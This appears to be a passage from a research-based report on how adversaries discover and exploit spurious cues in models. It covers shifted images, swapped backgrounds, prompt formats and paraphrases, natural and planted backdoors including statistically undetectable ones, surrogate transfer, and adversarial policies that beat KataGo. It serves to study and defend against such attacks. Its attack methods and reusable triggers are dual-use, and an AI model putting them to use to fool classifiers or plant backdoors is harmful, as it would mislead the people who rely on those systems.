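| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5) | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7) | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 53.0% | 67.1% |

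On average, a change to an image altered the smallest Qwen3-VL model's answer 7.9 percent of the time, but 37.6 percent of images had at least one change that altered the answer. Both figures include printed instructions, the most disruptive change. Shifts alone altered the answer 6.2 percent of the time, and 16.8 percent of images had at least one shift that did so.

Average accuracy can hide the problem partly because some changes to an image correct a wrong answer. Across 27,944 shifted images, Wani and colleagues counted 694 answers that went from right to wrong and 618 that went from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. An adversary who wants an error can use only the shifts that produced the 694 new errors.

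It is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed since 2017, because the experiments differ in several ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried only two rotations per image and did not combine them with shifts, while Engstrom's team tried 775 combinations. The tasks also differ, and the 15 percent maximum for GPT-4o counts changed answers, while the 97 percent for the CIFAR-10 network counts errors. The newer results show that a gap remains, and Wani and colleagues' comparison gives no sign that larger models close it. The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

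### Backgrounds

An image's background is a spurious cue that an adversary can change a great deal. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in a second it came from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Both sets contained the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

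This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. These are averages over random backgrounds, whereas the 87.5 percent figure mentioned earlier comes from searching for a bad background for each object.

Some backgrounds fooled the network on many objects. The most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for up to 52 percent of objects that were not insects. Most insect backgrounds fooled the network far less often, so a test with randomly chosen backgrounds would give little weight to the most effective one. An adversary who finds that background can reuse it without a new search for each photograph.

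The 6 to 22 points and the 87.5 percent are not strictly comparable. The first is the loss of accuracy relative to same-class backgrounds, across ten networks. The second is the share of objects for which the network names the background's class instead of the object's. It excludes other errors, such as answering "fish" for a dog on a leaf. A closer comparison is with the total error on random backgrounds, which was 24 percent for ResNet-50, a common image network, after training on the nine classes. The search therefore more than tripled the error, assuming that the 87.5 percent figure comes from a similar network.

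Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. Its accuracy on random backgrounds was 71.5 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for a network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. On backgrounds that always came from one particular wrong class, its accuracy was 71.1 percent, compared with 48.8 percent. But on ordinary photographs, its accuracy was lower, at 73.2 percent compared with 86.0 percent. A company whose users never choose their backgrounds to mislead the model would therefore usually be better off with the network trained on ordinary photographs.

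The retrained network's scores are still averages over many backgrounds, so they do not measure how many objects have at least one background that fools the network. On ImageNet, Engstrom's team found that training on random changes helped much more against random changes than against the worst ones, and the same could be true of backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 that more accurate ImageNet networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed. More recent work suggests that models still rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 models on objects pasted into 1,137 scenes, ranking each pairing by how much the object differed from what the scene originally contained. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most dissimilar pairings than on the most similar. Every model declined, including CLIP, which learns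 from images paired with text.

The range resembles the one from 2020, but the two experiments use different classes and define a mismatch differently, so comparing them cannot show whether models have improved. Bersch and colleagues averaged over scenes and did not search for the worst background for each object. Most scenes lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, but a smaller group raised it. Nature scenes caused most of the harm, while scenes with human surroundings more often helped. An adversary would pick from the harmful scenes, so the average probably understates the damage they could do.

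### Prompt formats and wordings

Language models are sensitive to the format of a prompt as well as its content. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the spacing, punctuation, capitalisation and numbering style of prompts for 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. In one task, deleting the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent.

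Testing more formats produced larger spreads. Increasing the number of formats from 10 to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17 percent of tasks. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, and the maximum spreads were 88 and 56 points, respectively.

As with tilted photographs, an adversary could not make a bad format more damaging by small steps. Sclar and colleagues made pairs of successive small edits and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did so about a third of the time, which is what chance would produce. An adversary does better by trying many unrelated formats.

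These spreads are large, but they still understate what an adversary could do with a different format for each question. Let $a(x, f)$ be 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly in format $f$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_f a(x,f)\Big] \;\le\; \min_f \mathbb{E}_x\big[a(x,f)\big]$$

The right side is the accuracy of the single worst format for the whole task, which Sclar and colleagues looked for. The left side is the accuracy when the adversary picks the worst format separately for each question. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right in one format and the other half right in a second. Both formats have an accuracy of 50 percent, so the spread is zero, but an adversary who can choose between them for each question reduces accuracy to zero.

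Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, identified the best and worst wordings separately for each request. They wrote ten paraphrases of every request, checked by hand that each read fluently and kept its meaning, and had models respond to all eleven versions. A GPT-4 model scored each response by estimating the chance that it was better than one from GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2 percent on average, 9.4 percent with the worst wording of each request, and 54.9 percent with the best.

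Larger models had higher average scores, but the gap between their average and worst-wording scores was not smaller. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average rose from 19.5 to 29.2 percent, while the worst-wording score rose only from 5.4 to 9.4 percent. Some of the gap may be noise in the scoring, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores falls below their average even if the wording has no effect.

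The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. Only 2 percent of requests had the same worst wording for all three Llama models, and almost none did for all seven models tested. Cao and colleagues also failed to predict the worst wording from a model's internal state or from the probability it assigned to the text. An adversary or defender who wants to find the worst wording would therefore need to try wordings on the target model itself or on a very good substitute.

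*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. The researchers paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and put them to 13 models, the most capable of which was GPT-4.1. They removed randomness from the models' answers, which avoids one source of noise that can inflate a worst-case score. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 percent on the original wording and averaged 89.7 percent across all wordings.

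Results on individual questions were much less stable. For some combinations of model and test, the result changed with the wording on up to 47 percent of questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so they did not affect accuracy. But the share of questions that a model got right under every wording was clearly lower than its ordinary accuracy. This gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

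This kind of worst-case score depends heavily on the quality of the paraphrases, because a single one that changes the meaning can make the model fail a question. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 percent of the pairs they checked had exactly the same meaning, so faulty paraphrases may have caused some of the failures. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions. On the other hand, nobody wrote these paraphrases to make the models fail, and someone who tried could probably find ones that cause more failures.

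### Whether one test can stand in for the other

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether, across 204 ImageNet models, those that did well under natural shifts also did well under changes chosen by an adversary. If so, a company could rank its models with the cheaper natural test.

More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the team first removed this effect. They predicted each model's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the standard one. A model's "effective robustness" is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

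$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the trend among models with no special training for robustness. If the trend predicts 65 percent and a model scores 68 percent, its effective robustness is three percentage points.

The natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Effective robustness on these photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial damage such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 with robustness to tiny optimised pixel changes. A model's result on ImageNetV2 therefore gave almost no information about how well it would withstand optimised pixel changes, beyond what its ordinary accuracy already suggested.

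This is weaker evidence about spurious cues, because tiny pixel changes differ from a new background or phrase, and ImageNetV2 was not designed to break any particular cue. A natural test in which backgrounds vary widely might be a much better predictor of how well a model resists backgrounds chosen by an adversary.

Taori and colleagues found a closer relationship when the natural test also measured the worst case. They took short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On one video collection, models trained to withstand tiny pixel changes scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction. But such training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Among networks of one common design, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with standard training.

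Reusing one set of difficult images to test every new model may also miss failures that an adversary could find. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs selected because one ResNet-50 network misclassified them. Models with lower standard accuracy than that network did little better than chance on the collection. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of standard accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues concluded that selecting images in this way does not necessarily produce a harder test for later models. A high score on an old collection of failures may show only that a new model fails on different images, and an adversary would look for those.

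## How an adversary finds out which cues a model uses

An adversary can sometimes find a spurious cue with common sense alone, as the duck seller does. Finding less obvious cues requires a search, and how hard that is depends on what the adversary has access to.

| Route | What the adversary needs | What it yields | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Query access | Cues that work on the target model | Query limits and coarse outputs |
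| Statistics of the training data | The data, or a similar public collection | Candidate cues for any model trained on it | The model may not rely on them |
| A surrogate model | A similar model to experiment on | Cues that work on the surrogate | They may not work on the target |
| Interpretability tools | The internals of the target or a surrogate | Cues that a person can often recognise and name | They work unevenly |
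| Other people | A forum, a friend or a published paper | Cues that are ready to use | The defender can read about them too |

### Trial and error

An adversary with query access can change one feature at a time and watch the output. The cost depends on how much detail the output gives. Suppose that the duck classifier gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. The scores of duck photographs cover that range evenly, and a certain background lowers the score by $s = 0.1$. A seller who sees the scores can discover this with one photograph, by submitting it with and without the background. A seller who sees only the decision discovers it when a photograph's original score lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens for one photograph in ten. The chance of seeing no change in any of $n$ photographs is

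$$(1-s)^n$$

With 30 photographs, this chance is about 4 percent. Testing 50 backgrounds on the same 30 photographs takes 1,530 queries, including one for each original, while the seller who sees scores needs 51.

In this example, hiding the scores makes the search take 30 times as much work but does not prevent it. It is also least effective at hiding the strongest cues. If the background lowered the score by 0.3, an adversary would need only nine photographs to have the same 4 percent chance of missing the effect. Research on pixel changes suggests that coarse outputs only slow an adversary down. As Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Less is More*, attackers who see only a classifier's top answer can still push an image towards an answer of their choice.

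A limit on queries works best against people who search alone. At 20 queries a day per account, one seller would need 77 days to make the 1,530 queries, but 20 sellers who pooled their results would finish in four. Sellers who hear about the background afterwards need no queries. A cue that works on many inputs is therefore especially valuable, because others can reuse it once one person has found it.

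Software can also search for cues that nobody would guess. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) used a genetic algorithm that could query the model but not inspect its internals. The algorithm made many random changes to the brightness, colour, frequency content or geometry of parts of an image. It kept the changes that came closest to the desired effect, then altered and recombined them over many rounds.

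Cerreta and Costa set out to make a classifier perform a second task that its owner never intended. Their main target was a commercial-grade detector of "not safe for work" images, such as nudity. They searched for changes to photographs of faces that made the detector respond differently to different demographic groups, and could then use its responses to sort faces by group. The attack exploits what the detector had already learned, since models often learn features outside their official task. It also worked on a classifier of handwritten digits, which they turned into a recogniser of letters. The experiment covered only two classifiers, but it shows that withholding a model's internals does not keep its biases secret.

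### Reading the training data

An adversary can also look for cues in a model's training data, without using the model. In the case of the bird backgrounds, anyone who counted how often each kind of bird appears on water in the training set would know which cue to try.

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, applied this idea to ImageNet by looking for image patterns that were strongly linked to certain labels. In a collection this large, many such links are coincidences. If someone compared 1,000 patterns with 1,000 labels, and each unrelated pair had a one in a thousand chance of passing the test, about 1,000 of the million pairs would pass by luck. Mandal and colleagues therefore used statistical controls to remove random correlations.

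Mandal and colleagues then tested whether the remaining patterns affected trained models. The patterns changed predictions directly and predictably, and their effects were more targeted than those of generic image damage and transferred across model architectures. Earlier researchers had found fixed patterns that mislead a model on many images, but generally by optimising them against that model or a surrogate. Mandal and colleagues built theirs from the statistics of the dataset. An adversary who does the same sends no queries during the search, so a company cannot detect the search by watching for suspicious traffic.

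The patterns appear to be weaker than a typical planted backdoor. According to a summary of the paper on the document-sharing site DocShare, the patterns moved the target label into the model's top few answers but did not consistently make it the first answer. That would be enough to mislead a filter that flags an image if a forbidden label is among the top five. An adversary who needs to change the first answer might have to combine the pattern with something else, or use it on images where the model is already unsure.

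Everyday objects are easier to use than statistical patterns because an adversary can put them in the picture. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues (2022) searched public image collections for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans and glasses, by building a graph that links objects found in the same images. They wanted to help researchers study backdoors with physical triggers. The objects become triggers only after someone changes the labels of the training images that contain them, so the work is not an attack on a clean model. But an adversary could use the same kind of graph to list objects to try, since an object that often accompanies a label is a plausible spurious cue for it.

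### Natural backdoors

A model can have a backdoor trigger, such as a small patch, without anyone planting it. Tao, Wang and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) that such triggers are common in models trained on clean data. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that makes a normally trained model misclassify inputs while people still see the original class. The transformation must work on most of the inputs the adversary cares about, unlike a change tailored to one photograph.

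Tao's team assumed an adversary with the model's weights and a small number of sample inputs. For the simplest trigger, a patch, the search looks for a mask $m$, which determines where the patch goes, and a pattern $\delta$, which determines what it looks like. The altered image is

$$g(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ to make the model give the adversary's chosen answer on as many sample images as possible, while keeping the patch small.

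*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, published version) reports 315 natural backdoors in 54 models downloaded from trusted sources, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9 percent of the image made one ImageNet network give the attacker's chosen answer on 93.8 percent of 50,000 images. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90 percent of test reviews. Existing scanners, designed to detect planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315.

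A stricter definition would exclude some of the 315 changes. One type of trigger replaces half of the image with a picture from another class, or blends the two. It worked on 99.95 percent of images on average, but a person might also hesitate over the right label. Other triggers look like random pixels and are closer to optimised noise than to a cue that someone could name. The word "tomatoes" is a much clearer example of a spurious cue, and an adversary could add it to a review by hand.

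Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the data alone is not enough to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing any labels. The pictures remained fairly realistic, but the trained model leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a new image. Someone inspecting the dataset could not tell whether an attacker had added the hats or whether cats in hats were simply popular. Other triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely.

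Every method for detecting planted triggers must therefore assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples contain it. They define the feature's strength as the improvement from one more such example:

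$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A training picture of a rare dog breed is likely to help a model a lot with other pictures of that breed, while another picture with grass in it makes little difference to how the model handles grass. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that an attacker's trigger is the feature for which an extra example helps the model most. Under that assumption, they prove guarantees for a method that finds the training examples containing the trigger, and an approximate version worked against a range of standard attacks. If the assumption is wrong, some other feature would make an even better trigger, and a company worried about exploitation should want to know about that feature wherever it came from.

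Some planted backdoors are much harder to find than a natural cue. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that even someone with all of the model's weights can't detect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the trainer's secret can efficiently find the inputs that exploit it. Planting such a backdoor requires control over training itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) finds that an attacker who plants a trigger only through the data has no such advantage, because others with comparable observations of the trigger can reconstruct it. A natural cue also comes from data and has no secret behind it, so if the data is public, an adversary and a defender have the same opportunity to find it.

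### Natural objects that change the label

Interpretability tools, which help people understand what a model has learned, can also suggest cues to an adversary. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues demonstrated this in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) with a copy/paste attack, which pastes one natural image into another to change the model's label. They first used an image generator to make patches that caused an ImageNet network to mistake bees for flies. These patches showed coloured circles, whereas pixel-level patches made for the same purpose had looked like noise. The researchers guessed that a real object with coloured circles might also work, and pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55 percent confident that the photograph showed a bee to 97 percent confident that it showed a fly.

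The guess required a person to look at the patches. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated this step with a tool named SNAFUE. For each attack, SNAFUE generates ten artificial patches and records how the network represents them. It then searches about 265,000 natural images for those the network represents most similarly, leaving out any the network already associates with the target label, and tests the 300 best candidates. The researchers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, and SNAFUE reproduced all of them.

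The researchers also ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. For each pair, SNAFUE chose ten natural images to paste into photographs of the first class so that the network would label the photographs as the second. Of these 50,000 images, 6.9 percent succeeded on at least half of the photographs tested. For comparison, the researchers pasted in pieces of real pictures of the target class, chosen with the same amount of screening, and 10.4 percent succeeded. SNAFUE's patches, which the network did not mistake for the target class on their own, were therefore about two-thirds as likely to work. For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, SNAFUE found an image that changed the label of at least one photograph.

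Some of the results suggest a bias in the data. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope made the network answer "carton", and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle made it answer "tricycle". The researchers attribute other errors, such as confusing black and white birds with killer whales, to how the network represents images. Both types of error are easy to describe in words, so they are easy to share.

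The method worked much less well between unrelated classes. Prompted by the risk that a car might fail to recognise a pedestrian, the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines. Only one of 1,000 natural images succeeded on at least half of the clothing photographs, although 54 percent of them succeeded on at least one. An adversary who wants to cause a specific, unlikely mistake may have to search for a vulnerable photograph as well as an object.

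Other interpretability tools vary in how much they would help an adversary. Overall, SNAFUE and the feature-level patches were better at helping people identify planted triggers than eight other tools that generate or search for features. Combining tools helped more than using one alone. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) found that 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, did poorly at revealing such triggers.

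Running SNAFUE requires access to the network's internals, but using its published results, or any published explanation that names the features behind a model's decisions, does not. An adversary who reads, for example, that cats make envelopes look like cartons to the model knows what to paste and where, and can check it with a few queries.

### Why a cue found in one model works on another

Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar shortcuts, probably in part because simplicity bias leads them to the same easy cues. An adversary can therefore look for cues in a surrogate model and use them against the deployed model.

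Tao's team tested this with eight networks trained on CIFAR-10. They searched for triggers that worked on three of the networks and tried them on the other five. Most of the triggers changed more than 70 percent of images to the chosen label, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among the ten classes. The team also trained three networks on different random samples of 80 percent of the training data. Patches found on one network worked on the other two between 81 and 96 percent of the time, and all consisted mainly of blue pixels. Any two such samples share about four-fifths of their images, so the result shows that a cue can survive a modest change in the data, but it is weaker evidence about a surrogate trained on an entirely different collection.

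Triggers also usually worked better on networks of the same family as the one they were found on. When Tao's team compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a newer design, triggers found on the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. One trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80 percent of the time on that model and 72 percent of the time on the ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. An adversary who wants a trigger to work on other models should therefore prefer a recognisable cue to a meaningless pattern.

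A model can also inherit a cue through distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Distillation on trusted data normally removes planted backdoors, because the trigger never appears in that data. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a trigger that exists in every dataset, the variance of an image's brightness, which roughly measures its contrast. Liu and colleagues tampered with the teacher's training data so that high variance predicted a chosen label. After distillation on clean data, the trigger still worked more than 98 percent of the time, compared with an average of 1.4 percent for earlier attacks. A teacher that had learned a similar link from untampered data might pass it on in the same way.

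### When transfer fails

Most research on transfer concerns tiny pixel changes rather than recognisable cues. In the standard test, described in *The Scissors Effect* (2026), the attacker has full access to the surrogate but none to the target, not even its outputs. Results vary widely. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) reports that such attacks are much less effective when the surrogate and target are different types of network. Yet *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) found that pixel changes developed using a neural network could also harm older classifiers that rely on hand-designed features, though it tested only one surrogate and one dataset.

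An attack developed on one network can fail on another with the same architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to withstand small pixel changes. With a common attack method, changes designed to fool the ordinary network did so every time, but they fooled the robust one only 0.4 percent of the time. Changes designed to fool the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6 percent of the time. Their different training led the two networks to respond to different details.

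These numbers may understate how well a visible cue would transfer, because the attacker could make only tiny changes. They may also overstate how well an outsider would do. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* points out that the usual tests assume both models learned from the same data and use the same labels. An adversary attacking a company's private model may not know what data it learned from or what labels it uses.

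AI agents can automate some of this work. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) present *ARMOR++*, a system in which several agents coordinate different kinds of image changes to mislead deepfake detectors without querying them. They note that these detectors often rely on fragile cues that depend on the architecture, which makes it hard to transfer an attack from a surrogate model. ARMOR++ is a research system, but people already have strong reasons to fool deepfake detectors. AI agents that rewrite product listings for sellers search in a similar way, using text.

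### Updating the model

Routine retraining on the same data is unlikely to remove a cue that an adversary has found, although it may make the cue less reliable. Tao's team tested this by training new networks with one setting changed at a time and trying the old triggers on them. Training on smaller batches of images lowered the triggers' success rates by around 20 percentage points, but most stayed at about 50 percent or higher. Changing the number of passes through the data or the learning rate had little effect.

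Larger changes to training protect a model better against cues an adversary has already found than against a new search. The robust ResNet-50 resisted almost all the pixel changes made on its ordinary counterpart. But when Tao's team searched for new patches on ImageNet networks with mild to moderate training of this kind, they found some that worked more than 70 percent of the time. Only the network with the most training of this kind withstood patches of the permitted size, and it classified 56 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 76 percent for a normal network.

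Updates may be more disruptive for an adversary who exploits the wording of a prompt. Cao and colleagues found that the worst wording for one language model was rarely the worst for another, so the adversary might have to repeat a long search when the model is replaced, though they could start with the wordings that worked before.

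## Position, viewpoint, camouflage and decoys

An adversary can mislead a model by changing the scene in front of it, without altering the model or its input file. In a board game, legal moves alone can be enough to beat programs that outplay every human. Outdoors, an adversary can choose a camera angle, add an object or repaint a surface. Each of these changes breaks a regularity that usually held in training.

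| What the adversary changes | What the model may have learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Their own posture | Opponents stand up and move normally | A simulated robot lies down |
| The pattern of a game | A simple rule shows which stones are safe | A Go player induces a large ring of stones |
| The viewpoint | Objects appear from familiar angles | The seller photographs a duck from directly above |
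| The placement of objects | Certain objects appear together | Someone adds a tennis ball to a scene |
| An object's surface | Vehicles have certain colours and textures | A printed film covers a car |
| The presence of a lookalike | Anything with this outline is an aircraft | Someone paints a silhouette on the ground |

### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots (the adversaries) to beat other simulated robots (the victims) at simple sports. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The victims had learned by self-play, practising against opponents that were also learning. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its internals, and could affect what the victim sensed only by moving its own body.

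The victim's way of playing was fixed, which turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $a$ the adversary's action and $\pi_v$ the victim's rule for choosing its action $a_v$. The adversary then faces an environment in which the next state follows

$$T_\alpha(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

where $T$ describes the simulated physics. The victim has become part of the environment, and the adversary can learn by trial and error what makes it fail. This took less than 3 percent as many time steps as the victims' own training, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

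The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's view with a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate when the runner sees it | Blocker's win rate when the runner's view is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
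| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did better when it could see a normal blocker, but much worse when it could see the adversarial one. The adversary therefore won almost entirely through what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it.

The method was less reliable where the rules limited the adversary's posture. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of matches. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controlled fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 numbers instead of 24. That fits the theory that controlling more dimensions makes an attack easier, although a four-legged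 robot may also be harder to topple.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. But when the team repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first one originally had. It also lay on the ground, but won by tripping the runner. The retraining seems to have removed one source of confusion but left the runner with a more ordinary weakness. Lim and Soh (2022) found in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such attacks also transfer between victims, so an adversary might train against a surrogate.

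### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially good at their sports, and a much stronger player might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations before it moves, with the amount of search measured in "visits".

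The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack also worked on the unpatched program, even when KataGo used a lot of search.

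| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search alone is not a practical defence. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a lost game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

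The adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific flaw in KataGo and is not simply a stronger player.

Finding the attack took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, but copying it was easy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received a two-stone head start when he played KataGo in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points, after nearly five hours of careful, ordinary play. The match conditions differed from those of the online games,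 but the gap is large enough to show that knowing the flaw helps a great deal.

People also used the attack against other programs more successfully than the trained adversary did. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Human players who understood the attack have beaten both, along with several other programs.

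### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using positions with such rings to start a small share of the program's practice games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the updated program, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training a new adversary against each defended program.

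| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 78% | 65,536 |

All the adversaries in the table used rings, though the rings varied in shape and size. To a person, these differences are minor and make the attack no harder to resist. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they were trained on but did not generalise reliably to others.

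The nine rounds of retraining gave partial protection. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known adversary took much less computation than finding a new one, with the attacks using 18 times as much as the defences over the nine rounds. A defender who wants to train against many attacks must supply the computation for most of that search.

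*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer parts, cut the original adversary's average success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But KataGo's updated versions had also resisted the original adversary, and they lost to new ones, so we can infer little from this result about how ResTNet would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

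KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, says the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights at essentially the same speed. This improvement in ordinary play does not show whether the network can withstand a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was smaller and weaker, and they did not rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem.

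Ke Jie, a Chinese Go player with eight world titles, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can still beat the best programs by playing messy, deliberately stupid moves, even after giving the program nine stones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is a player's opinion, not a test, but it matches what Wang's team found.

### Spurious cue or unfamiliar situation?

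A spurious cue predicts the right answer in training. Large rings of endangered stones hardly occur in training, so KataGo's failure may reflect inexperience as well as reliance on a spurious cue. The two explanations overlap because a model facing an unfamiliar position applies a rule that worked on familiar ones.

Wu has proposed a rule that KataGo, a Go-playing program, may use to judge whether a group of stones is safe. A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. An easy way for such a network to judge safety is to add up the empty points next to each stone and pass the running total along the chain. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can go round and count the same empty points again, so a doomed group looks safe. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the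 ring but left the surrounding fight unchanged.

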